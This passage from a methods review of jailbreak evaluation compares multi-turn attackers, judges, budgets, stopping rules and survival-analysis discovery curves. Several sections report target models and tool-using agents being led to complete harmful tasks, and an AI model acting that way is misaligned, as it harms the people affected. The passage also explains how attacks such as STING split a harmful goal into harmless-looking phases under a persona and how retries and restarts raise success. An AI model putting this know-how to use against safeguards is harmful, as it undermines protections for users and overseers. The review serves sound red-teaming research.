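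Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the target's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. On Llama 2 13B, the average success rate of one sample stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 samples turn a small chance per sample into a much larger chance of at least one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how the chance of success varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and shows that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of samples grows.

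### Tries that build on earlier ones

The assumption that attempts are independent also fails for adaptive attackers. An attacker's chance of success may rise if it changes its approach after a refusal, or fall if it keeps rewording an idea that won't work. Retries within a conversation share the same earlier turns, so a bad opening can hurt all of them.

The benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its 15 rounds are in effect restarts by an attacker that remembers its failures. In the first round alone, the ASR was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range for the full budget, 8.3% to 19.0%. Both versions describe 945 attacks, so the difference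 probably comes from a change in scoring.

Across the three targets, three of the 945 attacks succeeded in the first round. If each round had carried the same independent chance of success, 15 rounds would have produced about 44 successes, but the actual total was 108. Rounds two and three added 32, as one would expect if the attacker learned something useful from the first replies. Later successes came more slowly, probably because the remaining attacks were harder.

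The ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 also changed with the number of rounds. After three rounds, Opus had the higher ASR, at 3.8% against 2.2% for GPT-5.4. After 15 rounds, GPT-5.4 had the higher ASR. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

In a separate control, Jain and colleagues tested the role of memory by running two attackers on three scenarios. One could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies, the other could not, and both had 15 tries. The first succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks and the second in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is clear even without them. The same budget of tries can evidently produce very different success rates, depending on what the attacker retains from earlier tries.

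They can also depend on whether the target keeps earlier exchanges. In another control, with Opus as the attacker, the ASR was 57.4% when the target started afresh each round and 31.5% when it kept them. So restarts and turns are not interchangeable, even in equal numbers. The size of this drop is specific to the tasks, though, as 12 of the 14 lost successes came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from meeting notes.

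### The same attackers with less search

Zhang and colleagues measured how much five multi-turn attackers depend on their budgets. Under the larger budget, each attacker had up to 50 interactions, with retries and restarts based on its original paper. Under the smaller one, every attacker had up to ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations had at most five turns under both budgets. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 159 HarmBench goals, first under the larger budget and then under the smaller one.

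| Attacker | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 79.3% | 24.1% → 24.8% | 72.3% → 73.0% | 61.0% → 57.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% → 80.5% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 83.7% → 62.9% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% → 30.8% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% → 79.3% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 93.1% → 88.7% |
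| X-Teaming | 87.9% → 71.7% | 56.6% → 31.8% | 89.9% → 69.2% | 76.6% → 45.3% |

Each attacker used its own judge to score success, so comparing the two figures within a cell is safer than comparing figures across attackers.

The attackers that lost most when budgets were cut are those whose flow control allows them to keep using more interactions. Chain of Attack keeps rewriting or going back until it succeeds or runs out of budget. ActorAttack starts again with a new actor when a script fails, and it lost more than half of its successes on every target when it was cut from five actors to one. X-Teaming starts again with a new plan, and it was cut from ten plans to one.

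The CrescendoX experiment helps to show how much of X-Teaming's drop in ASR under a smaller budget comes from losing restarts and how much from cutting plans short. It gave X-Teaming no restarts and up to 20 interactions, enough to complete any single plan (five turns, each with one message and up to three retries). On GPT-5, X-Teaming's ASR was 31.8% with ten interactions, 32.7% with 20, and 56.6% with 50 interactions and restarts, so almost all of the drop seems to come from the missing restarts. On GPT-4o, the rates were 71.7%, 81.8% and 87.9%, so more than half of the drop came from cutting plans short.

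The larger budget barely changed Crescendo's results because Zhang and colleagues' version retries only after an outright refusal and does not restart in either setting. Allowing ten retries per turn instead of three made no clear difference, perhaps because a target that has refused several versions of a message will usually refuse the next one too. Crescendo did five points better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, presumably by chance, which suggests that other differences of this size deserve little weight.

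Crescendo does benefit from search. In the original evaluation, it succeeded in just over half of its runs against GPT-4, but with ten runs per goal it succeeded at least once on nearly every goal. Zhang and colleagues' larger setting left out repeated runs, the kind of budget that had helped Crescendo most.

### Matching budgets

Testers can give every attacker the same budget as a control, but they have to decide what to hold equal. Nguyen and colleagues limited both rewriting and DeepInception to five replies per goal, which reversed the ranking of the two. The limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches, each with up to five revisions, to one search.

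The any-of-K formula gives a rough estimate of how much those searches helped. With one search, rewriting succeeded on 16% of goals. If all goals were equally difficult, five independent searches would succeed on 58%. That is close to the 64% that Nguyen and colleagues observed with five, so the loss of four restarts could explain most of the fall. Five searches of one revision each would also have used five replies, and might have produced a different ranking. For DeepInception, the formula predicts a rise from 32% with one reply to 85% with five, but the observed rate was 66%, as one would expect if some goals were much harder than others. These calculations are only rough checks because there were only 50 goals.

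For attacks that use a single message, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing attacks at the same number of target calls. Every black-box attack has to call the target, and testers can count the calls without knowing anything about the target's internal computation. Real attackers can also make only a limited number of calls, because providers impose rate limits and may suspend accounts. He and colleagues count every reply, including refusals, blocked replies and any replies during the attack's warm-up.

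Their results show why one matched budget may not be enough. They compared TAP, the tree-search attack, with Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and needs no attacker model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. The main argument for reporting the whole discovery curve is that each ranking is correct for its budget.

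Attacks limited to the same number of target calls can still use different amounts of computation. With at most 20 target calls per goal against GPT-5, TAP made an average of 45 calls to its attacker model, while Best-of-N made none. He et al. therefore report attacker calls separately. They did not test multi-turn attacks, where the number of target calls is an even poorer measure of computation because a call at turn five makes the target process four earlier exchanges as well as the new message.

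*Not All Turns Matter* applies a looser version of this control to multi-turn attackers. Each gets one attempt per goal and at most five turns, and the single-turn attacks used for comparison are configured to make roughly as many target calls. A tight common limit arguably favours attackers designed for short searches. ActorAttack, for example, loses much of what distinguishes it when limited to one actor. This is a reason to test at a larger matched budget as well, since a comparison with unequal budgets would not show which attacker uses its tries better.

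### Repeating the plain request

Comparing two attacks under matched budgets shows which one makes better use of the same number of tries, but not whether either does better than repeatedly sending the harmful request unchanged.

Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, using the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison whose political prompts they had criticised. That comparison allowed each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries but tried each unmodified request only once, as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of requests. The best jailbreak in the comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

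The comparison is suggestive, but the judges were different and 83% may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, with 100 replies to each of 50 unmodified requests at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A classifier from the same source as Chouldechova and colleagues' judge rated at least one reply successful for 80% of requests. That share fell to 50% with a language model following a detailed rubric, and to about 42% in an informal manual check. Some of the accepted replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

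Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to make such mistakes. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, an attack will appear to succeed on about 40% of goals after 50 tries at each, even if every reply failed. Still, no attacks counted as successes under the rubric with a single reply per request, so the rise to 50% probably includes some real successes. A model that refuses a request once may answer it if the user asks again.

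The baseline of plain repetition is much weaker against recent models. He et al. gave Best-of-N and TAP 20 target calls for each of 100 requests. Best-of-N is slightly stronger than plain repetition because it varies the text, but it succeeded on only 7% of requests against GPT-5 and 12% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50% and 43%, so most of its success on these two models must come from its choice of messages. The gap was narrower on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where TAP succeeded on 12% of requests and Best-of-N on 2%.

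A resampling baseline takes little compute because it needs no attacker model, and studies that report any-of-K success should include one as standard. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request the same generation settings and the same number of replies as the attack, and keeping the result for each goal. For a multi-turn attacker with ten interactions, the baseline is ten separate conversations, each containing only the plain request and scored by the same judge. The tester can then separate the goals that the attacker achieved by holding a conversation from those that ten plain requests would also have achieved.

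## Stopping rules and the judge inside the loop

The stopping rule determines how much of its budget an attacker uses. In many attackers, a judge model decides after every reply whether to stop. The same judge often decides whether the attack counts as a success, so its mistakes can affect the attack success rate (ASR) twice.

### Two jobs for one judge

The in-loop judge helps steer or end the attack, so an error it makes can change the rest of the conversation. The final judge scores the attack afterwards, and an error at that stage changes one entry in the results.

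Using one model both to stop the attack and to score it is simple and applies the same definition of success to both, but the search then favours whatever that judge accepts, including its mistakes. *SEMA-Auto* gives an example with TRACE, the trained attacker from *Not All Turns Matter* (the paper titled *TRACE* is a separate work). TRACE stops when the HarmBench classifier accepts a reply. Against Qwen2.5-3B on AdvBench, TRACE had a success rate of 97.7% and SEMA-Auto 95.6% when that classifier also did the final scoring. When GPT-4o-mini scored the same attacks with a written rubric, TRACE fell to 76.3% and SEMA-Auto to 87.1%. TRACE's training reward also came from the HarmBench classifier, so the stopping rule is probably only part of the reason.

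A judge's feedback can also give the attacker information that a real adversary would lack. The attacker in *AMT-X* receives scores and a checklist of what is still missing from the target's answer, and the paper acknowledges that someone attacking a deployed model would not normally have this help. A real adversary can read the replies but may not be able to tell reliably whether technical instructions are complete.

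### Four ways to end an attack

The most common rule ends the conversation at the first judged success. *SEMA-Auto* writes it as

T = min({t : s_t ≥ η} ∪ {T_max}),

where T is the last turn, s_t is the in-loop judge's score for the reply at turn *t*, η is the score needed to stop, and T_max is the turn limit. In its experiments, Crescendo stops at 80 out of 100 and X-Teaming at 5 out of 5.

A low threshold ends conversations early, possibly before the target has given much detail. The SEMA-Auto attacker used an average of 1.02 turns when trained with a success threshold of 0.7, and 2.47 turns when trained with a threshold of 0.95. In *AMT-X*, the success rate was 97.6% to 100% when a reply needed to pass only one critical item on the checklist, and 66.7% to 78.6% when it had to pass them all. If conversations stopped at the lenient threshold, the strict rate would underestimate what the attacker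 could have obtained by continuing.

Fixing the length of the conversation, as in GOAT and SEMA, removes the need for a judge to decide when to stop, but the attacker may continue after it has succeeded and end with the target refusing.

Other programs stop after several refusals in a row, which saves money on goals that seem unlikely to succeed. But a target that refuses at first and complies later can then look as robust as one that never complies. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, 73 of the 108 successful attacks needed more than three rounds, so a rule that stopped after three failures would have missed about two thirds of them. An attack stopped this way is "censored" in statistical terms, meaning that its outcome at the full budget is unknown.

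The attacker model can also decide for itself when to stop, but an untrained model may do this badly. In SEMA-Auto's tests, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that satisfied the request but included a disclaimer. Swapping the order of "continue" and "stop" in the instructions changed the share of turns on which it stopped from 3.9% to 44%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its decisions worse, because the attacker soon learned either to stop every time or never to stop.

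The developers solved this by training the decision to stop separately from the attack. During training, GPT-4.1 scored each reply, and the attacker learned to stop if the score was at least 0.9. The finished attacker needs no judge in the loop, but its stopping rule is based on GPT-4.1's scoring, so training with a different judge might have produced different stopping behaviour.

### Stopping on a false positive

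Extra turns, like repeated samples, give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in ten failed turns is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40,

so the tester would count 40% of failed attacks as successes. With five turns the figure would be 23%. Replies within a conversation often resemble one another, so real errors probably cluster, which would make these figures lower. An attacker that reads the scores and adjusts its messages to raise them could push the figures up.

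A tester who ran all ten turns and counted any accepted reply would get the same 40%, so stopping early does not cause these errors. But it does end the conversation at the mistaken reply, and the attacker loses the remaining turns, in which it might have succeeded. A better judge can later reject the false success, but the transcript won't show whether the attacker would have gone on to a real one.

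Some in-loop verdicts change even when the same judge scores the same reply again. *SEMA-Auto* resent the final replies from conversations that Crescendo and X-Teaming had ended as successes to the same judges, with the same instructions and settings. Crescendo's judge again gave a score high enough to stop the conversation in 82.8% of cases, and X-Teaming's did so in 92.0%. Both judges ran on GPT-4o, whose output can vary between identical calls even at a temperature of zero.

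When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, 71.0% of the new scores were 0 out of 100, so these were not mainly borderline cases. This does not show which verdict was right. Russinovich and colleagues had found that Crescendo's original judge sometimes withheld a success label because the content was unsafe, and some of the zeros could come from the same fault. Either way, a rule that stops at the first high score will count some chance high scores as successes, along with the real ones.

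Disagreement between different judges is larger. TRACE and TROJail, another trained attacker, ended a conversation once the HarmBench classifier labeled it a success. The GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with that label for only 61.6% of these conversations with TRACE and 51.6% with TROJail.

### Successes lost at the last reply

Scoring only the final reply gives the judge a single chance to make a false positive, but it misses any earlier success that the attacker did not repeat. *SEMA-Auto* measured this loss by scoring every turn of each conversation. A conversation counted as won if the judge marked any reply as a success, and that win counted as lost if the same judge rejected the final reply. The table gives the share of won HarmBench conversations that each attacker lost in this way, averaged over five targets.

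| Attacker | What ends the conversation before the turn limit | Lost, GPT-4o-mini judge | Lost, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | End of the script | 30.8% | 20.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | End of the script | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| SEMA-Auto | The attacker's decision | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| TROJail | HarmBench classifier | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| X-Teaming | Its own GPT-4o judge | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| TRACE | HarmBench classifier | 8.4% | 6.1% |
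| Crescendo | Its own GPT-4o judge | 6.1% | 10.7% |

The two attackers that cannot stop early lost the most. Among those with an in-loop judge, the loss was smaller when the final judge was similar to the one in the loop. TRACE and TROJail lost some successes even when scored by the same classifier they use to decide when to stop, because they stop only when its confidence is above 90%, while the final scoring accepts anything above 50%.

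Some of these losses are probably not real. If the judge wrongly accepts a reply at turn three and correctly rejects the last one, the conversation counts as a lost success although the attack never worked. Longer conversations give more opportunities for this, which may exaggerate the difference between SEMA's seven turns and X-Teaming's average of 3.5.

GOAT is not in the table, but the paper's other results show that it is affected far more. Under the HarmBench classifier, its average success rate was 17.6% when only the last reply counted and 63.0% when any of the ten replies did. The rates for X-Teaming were 52.2% and 60.1%, and for Crescendo 42.8% and 47.9%. The same conversations therefore make GOAT the weakest of the three when only the last reply counts and the strongest when any reply does. GOAT's designers count any unsafe reply as a success, so they did not build it to end on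 one, which is what a last-reply score measures.

*SEMA-Auto* argues for scoring the last reply because counting every turn gives one attack several chances. If every turn counts, a fairer comparison for a ten-turn conversation would be a single-turn attacker with ten attempts. The paper also argues that an attacker should detect when it has succeeded, but accepts that a later refusal cannot take back what the target has already written.

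This position is reasonable for comparing attackers but less convincing for measuring a target's robustness, because the target produced the harmful text whether or not the attacker noticed. A person using the same attacker could read the conversation and keep the useful reply. The any-reply rate reflects that risk better, provided the tester controls its false positives.

### Equal targets, unequal scores

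Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the average ASR when each goal gets one scored reply. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Then

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where E(ASR) is the ASR that the tester would get on average. The first term counts real successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts failures that it mistakes for successes.

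In their example, attacks on two targets actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the expected measured ASR is 0.46 for the first target and 0.60 for the second. From these figures, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 0.76 and 0.16 on the first target, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more successes on the first target and counts more failures as successes on the second, a difference that its overall accuracy would not reveal.

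Judges' error rates can differ between target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models. Error rates can also depend on the attack method. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make the target produce confused text that a judge wrongly counts as a successful attack.

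If the tester knows the two error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two targets, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 0.5. The tester would need people to label a sample of replies for each combination of target and attacker. The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies any error in the estimates.

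When a judge scores several replies in an attack, its error rates must describe the whole attack. For example, a judge that never misses a success but has a 5% FPR per reply has a 40% FPR for a failed attack with ten independent replies. If the attacker really succeeds on 20% of goals, the expected ASR is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 52%. With five replies and the same true success rate, the expected ASR is 38%.

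### Checking successes with three judges

Zhang and colleagues tested how much five published attacks depend on their own judges. They first measured each attack's success rate with its usual judge, then counted only the successes that three judges all accepted. Two of these judges, adapted from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, return yes or no. The third, adapted from ActorAttack and X-Teaming, scores harmfulness from 1 to 5. The results below come from the larger of the two budgets they tested.

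| Attacker | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |

Foot-in-the-Door drops from third place to last on GPT-4o, while Crescendo rises from fourth to second. Foot-in-the-Door's own judge seems unusually lenient toward it. That judge and Chain of Attack's, both of which give yes-or-no verdicts, generally produced similar success rates, but Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes for Foot-in-the-Door as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it.

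Requiring all three judges to agree excludes any real success that one of them misses. If each judge independently recognised 90% of real successes, all three would accept only 73%. The confirmed rates may therefore be too low, though this alone would not explain why Foot-in-the-Door's rate falls by 69 points and Crescendo's by nine. All three judges also ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which requiring agreement would not catch.

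A larger budget also appears less useful under this check. On GPT-5, it raised Chain of Attack's success rate by 35 points according to the attack's own judge, but only 9.5 points according to all three judges. On GPT-4o, it raised Foot-in-the-Door's own-judge rate from 79.3% to 86.8%, while the confirmed rate was 17.6% under both budgets. Much of the extra search evidently produced replies that satisfied only the attack's own judge. An attacker with a stricter judge in the loop might have used the same budget to find better replies.

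### When the in-loop judge matters little

Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the in-loop judge had almost no effect on how often attacks succeeded, which seems to contradict these results. They ran PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, with Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B as attackers, and changed only the judge. Stronger judges agreed more closely with the HarmBench classifier, which scored every reply afterwards, but the share of goals with at least one success in 25 tries stayed nearly constant.

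However, when the researchers scored only the prompt that the judge had ranked highest, the success rate rose with the judge's capability. They conclude that the in-loop judge affects which prompt the attacker selects but not the quality of the prompts the attacker writes, so an expensive judge inside the loop is unnecessary if a separate one can choose the prompt afterwards.

The two findings are compatible because the in-loop judge was used differently in each. In Zhang and colleagues' own-judge figures, its verdict determined whether an attack counted as a success. In Panfilov and colleagues' 25-try figures, a separate judge scored every reply afterwards, so successes that the in-loop judge missed still counted, and failures that it marked as successes did not. The separate judge still had 25 chances to produce a false positive, however, so researchers still need to measure its error rate.

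The result may not extend to conversations, since Panfilov and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with Crescendo. In PAIR, the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones, and a bad verdict need not damage the next attempt. In X-Teaming, the score determines whether the attacker advances or rewrites its message, and later turns build on the exchanges it keeps. A weak judge could therefore lead the conversation to a point where the attack can no longer succeed, and scoring the conversation afterwards would not fix that.

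To find out whether a weak in-loop judge is good enough to steer a multi-turn attack, a tester could run the attacker with a weak judge and with a strong one, let every conversation continue to the same limit, and save all the replies, including those that the program deletes from the target's history. A separate judge would then score them all. If the any-reply success rate were similar in both versions, the weak judge would be good enough.

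## Reporting success as a curve over turns, attempts and compute

Two attackers can reach the same attack success rate with very different amounts of work. In tests by He and colleagues, single-prompt attacks could make up to 100 calls to Llama 3.1 8B for each of 200 HarmBench goals. Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming, in which a model builds up a varied collection of prompts, both succeeded on 96.0% of the goals. Best-of-N averaged 27.4 calls per goal and Rainbow Teaming averaged 17.9, counting a failed goal as 100 calls. The final success rate doesn't show this difference, or whether the last 50 calls achieved anything.

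A discovery curve shows both, because it plots the share of goals achieved by each point in the budget.

### STING: discovery curves for tool-using agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., ICML 2026) reports such curves for agents, models that can act through tools such as a browser or a file system. Its attacker, STING, divides the work among four models. A strategist invents a harmless-looking persona and splits the goal into phases, such as finding some material, altering it and posting it. An attacker plays the persona and works on one phase at a time. After each reply, a refusal detector checks whether the target declined. If the target did not decline, a phase-completion checker decides whether it actually carried out the step. The attacker receives the reason for the verdict, then retries the phase or moves on. A strategy succeeds once the target has completed every phase.

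The goals come from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Talokar and colleagues used 44 behaviours in four wordings each (more detailed or less detailed, with or without tool names), for a total of 176 prompt instances. STING could try up to ten strategies per instance, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success.

The main results use the AgentHarm score, which reflects how many hand-written checks the target's actions satisfy, such as using the right tools in the right order. STING's score for an instance is the highest score that any of its strategies reached.

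| Target | Single prompt | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

STING roughly doubled the score for three of the five targets, but the comparison favours it because it kept the best of up to ten strategies while each single prompt apparently had one try. The gain for Gemini 3 Flash is within the margin of error (about six points either way), and repeating the single prompt a few times might have matched it. X-Teaming, adapted to the same tools and given five strategies, scored between 2.2 and 27.0, below the single prompt on every target. It was designed for chatbots and seems to transfer badly to agents.

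Two targets can have similar AgentHarm scores but different ASRs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same score, but STING completed all its phases on about 44% of instances against GPT-5.1 and 29% against Claude. One reason is that a target can sometimes complete a phase from its own knowledge, without using the tools that the score depends on.

STING depends heavily on its strategist. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the attacker and both checkers with a smaller model, the average score on Qwen3-Next hardly changed. When they also replaced the strategist, Gemini 3 Pro, with Qwen3.5-27B, the score fell from about 70 to 59.

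### Treating a jailbreak as an event in time

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Talokar and colleagues apply it by letting S be the number of the first strategy that succeeds on a goal, with S = ∞ if none does. They then define

Sur(s) = P(S > s)

Dis(s) = P(S ≤ s) = 1 − Sur(s)

h(s) = P(S = s | S ≥ s).

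The survival function Sur(s) is the chance that the first *s* strategies all fail against the target, and the discovery function Dis(s) is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. The hazard h(s) is the chance that strategy *s* succeeds on a goal when all the earlier strategies have failed.

To summarise a curve in one number, they add up its values:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S_max).

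In Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), "restricted" means that the sum stops at the budget limit S_max. A higher RMJD means that successes are more common or come earlier.

| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A, discovery | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.90 |
| Target A, hazard | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Target B, discovery | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
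| Target B, hazard | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 | |

Both targets have an ASR of 60%, but A's RMJD is much higher. A goal achieved with the first of five strategies adds 5 to the total, one achieved with the fifth adds 1, and one never achieved adds nothing. RMJD is this total divided by the number of goals. From the same curves, an attacker that stops at its first success would use on average 2.7 strategies per goal against A and 3.95 against B.

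RMJD can still mislead because it is a single number. A's curve has been flat since the second strategy, while B's hazard is rising. If A's curve stayed flat for five more strategies and B's hazard stayed at 0.27, A would end at 60% and B at 92%, yet their RMJDs would be almost equal, at 5.9 and 5.8. B is safer than A against an attacker with one or two strategies but less safe against an attacker with ten, so a tester should publish the curve as well as the RMJD.

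In STING's results, the five targets ranked in the same order whatever the number of strategies, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. A single ASR would have ranked them correctly, but the curves were needed to show that the ranking did not depend on the budget.

### Goals still unachieved when the budget ends

When ten strategies fail, the goal is censored at the budget limit, because the tester knows only that S is greater than ten.

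Talokar and colleagues estimate their curves with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each step it takes the number of goals still under attack, n_k, and the number achieved at that step, d_k, and multiplies the shares that resisted:

Sur(s) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_s/n_s).

Kaplan–Meier gives the same success rate as simple counting if every unachieved goal receives the full budget. It becomes useful when some attacks end early for an unrelated reason. Suppose the first strategy achieves 20 of 100 goals, an outage then ends the attack on 40 others, and the second strategy achieves 10 of the remaining 40. Simple counting gives 30%. Kaplan–Meier gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40%, because it assumes that the second strategy would have achieved the interrupted goals at the same rate as the remaining 40.

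That assumption fails when the attacker gives up after several refusals. The abandoned goals are probably harder than the rest, so the estimated curve will be too high. The usual confidence intervals also assume that instances are independent. AgentHarm's four wordings of one behaviour are unlikely to be independent, so the intervals around STING's curves are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Hazard ratios and when they fail

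Curves for different conditions can also differ because of the goals in them. To isolate the effect of the attack's language, Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox proportional-hazards model, stratified by goal:

h_i(s | x) = h⁰_i(s) × exp(β × x).

Here h⁰_i(s) is the baseline hazard for goal *i* in English, x marks the language, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. Each goal has its own baseline, so the model compares languages only within the same goal, and an easy goal cannot make a language look effective.

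For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu's hazard ratio was 0.44 to 0.74. Near the middle of that range, a strategy with a 20% chance in English would have about an 11% chance in Telugu. The final ASRs were 85% and 80%, so a tester who looked only at the end of the budget would have seen a much smaller difference. In Telugu, the agent's AgentHarm score was slightly higher than in English, so it was not more cautious, but it used the tools less accurately and the results often did not complete the phase. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in French, Ukrainian and Urdu had higher hazards than attacks in English, while no language stood out for GPT-5.1. Less widely used languages therefore gave no consistent advantage, contrary to earlier findings on chatbots.

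A Cox model assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every step, which is not true of targets A and B. A's hazard is five times B's at the first strategy, 1.8 times at the second and zero from the third onward. A single hazard ratio would be an average of these values and would be wrong at every strategy.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, found violations of the proportional-hazards assumption in real conversations. Nine models answered questions correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change their answers. The study counted the first wrong answer as failure, so it concerns steadiness under pressure rather than jailbreaks. A standard diagnostic showed that the effect of an abrupt change in content between two user messages on the hazard varied across turns. The researchers prefer accelerated-failure-time models, in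 which a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure.

Those models had a prediction error of about 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the diagnostic. Predicting 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, so the Cox models probably had some further problem. One of the preferred models had a suspiciously low error of 0.000 at the eighth turn. Its inputs summarised whole conversations and may have revealed how long each one lasted.

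### What to put on the horizontal axis

STING's curves plot success against the number of strategies tried, but strategies differ in length. In one test, its plans averaged 3.4 phases, so an attack that goes smoothly might succeed in three or four messages, while a failed one uses all ten turns. Ten failed strategies can therefore take far more than ten times as many turns as one quick success.

A curve over turns shows how much conversation the target withstands before it fails. This suits an attacker like GOAT, which can seek a harmful answer at any point. It is less informative for Foot-in-the-Door because the early messages are supposed to be harmless, so the curve will tend to stay near zero and rise towards the end against almost any target.

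Counting only target calls leaves out the calls made to the attacker model. He et al. measured how many of each an attack needed to reach a given success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. ReNeLLM, which rewrites and disguises a request, generally needed fewer target calls than PAIR but more attacker calls, because a draft can fail its filter and be rewritten several times before the target sees it. Which attack ranks as more efficient at the same success rate therefore depends on which calls are counted.

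Which of two attacks is cheaper overall depends on the prices of target and attacker calls. Suppose attack X needs 4 target calls and 20 attacker calls, and attack Y needs 12 of each. If a target call costs 1 cent and an attacker call 0.2 cents, X costs 8 cents and Y costs 14.4. With the prices reversed, X costs 20.8 cents and Y still costs 14.4.

Token counts include the conversation history that the model reprocesses at every turn. If every attacker message has 100 tokens and every reply has 400, five separate single-message calls process 2,500 tokens, while one five-turn conversation processes 7,500. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of the attacker, target and judge, including the hidden tokens that reasoning models generate before they answer, which it gets from the provider's records. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots ASR against tokens per query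 and shows that PAIR succeeded often but used many more tokens than several attacks with competitive success rates.

A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots success against floating-point operations (FLOPs). It estimates each model's FLOPs as 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) and adds up the totals for the target, attacker and judge.

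They tested three single-prompt attacks on Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after one of its later training stages. With ten queries, PAIR succeeded on 75% of HarmBench goals and a set of fixed templates on 67%. But PAIR needed 79.9 trillion FLOPs per goal to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 40.9 trillion for the templates and 521.2 trillion for GCG, which tests 128 candidate changes at every step. PAIR's change of rank is harder to interpret than ReNeLLM's, because the first ranking uses success at ten queries and the second uses the compute needed to reach 50%. The templates may have needed fewer queries, as well as less compute, to reach 50%.

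The absolute figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, so by the formula each verdict should take about 32 trillion FLOPs. Yet Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the templates reached 50% on the original Tulu 3 model, before safety training, with a total of 9.2 trillion FLOPs. Counting the judge's full compute for both attacks would narrow the relative gap in compute per query between PAIR and the templates.

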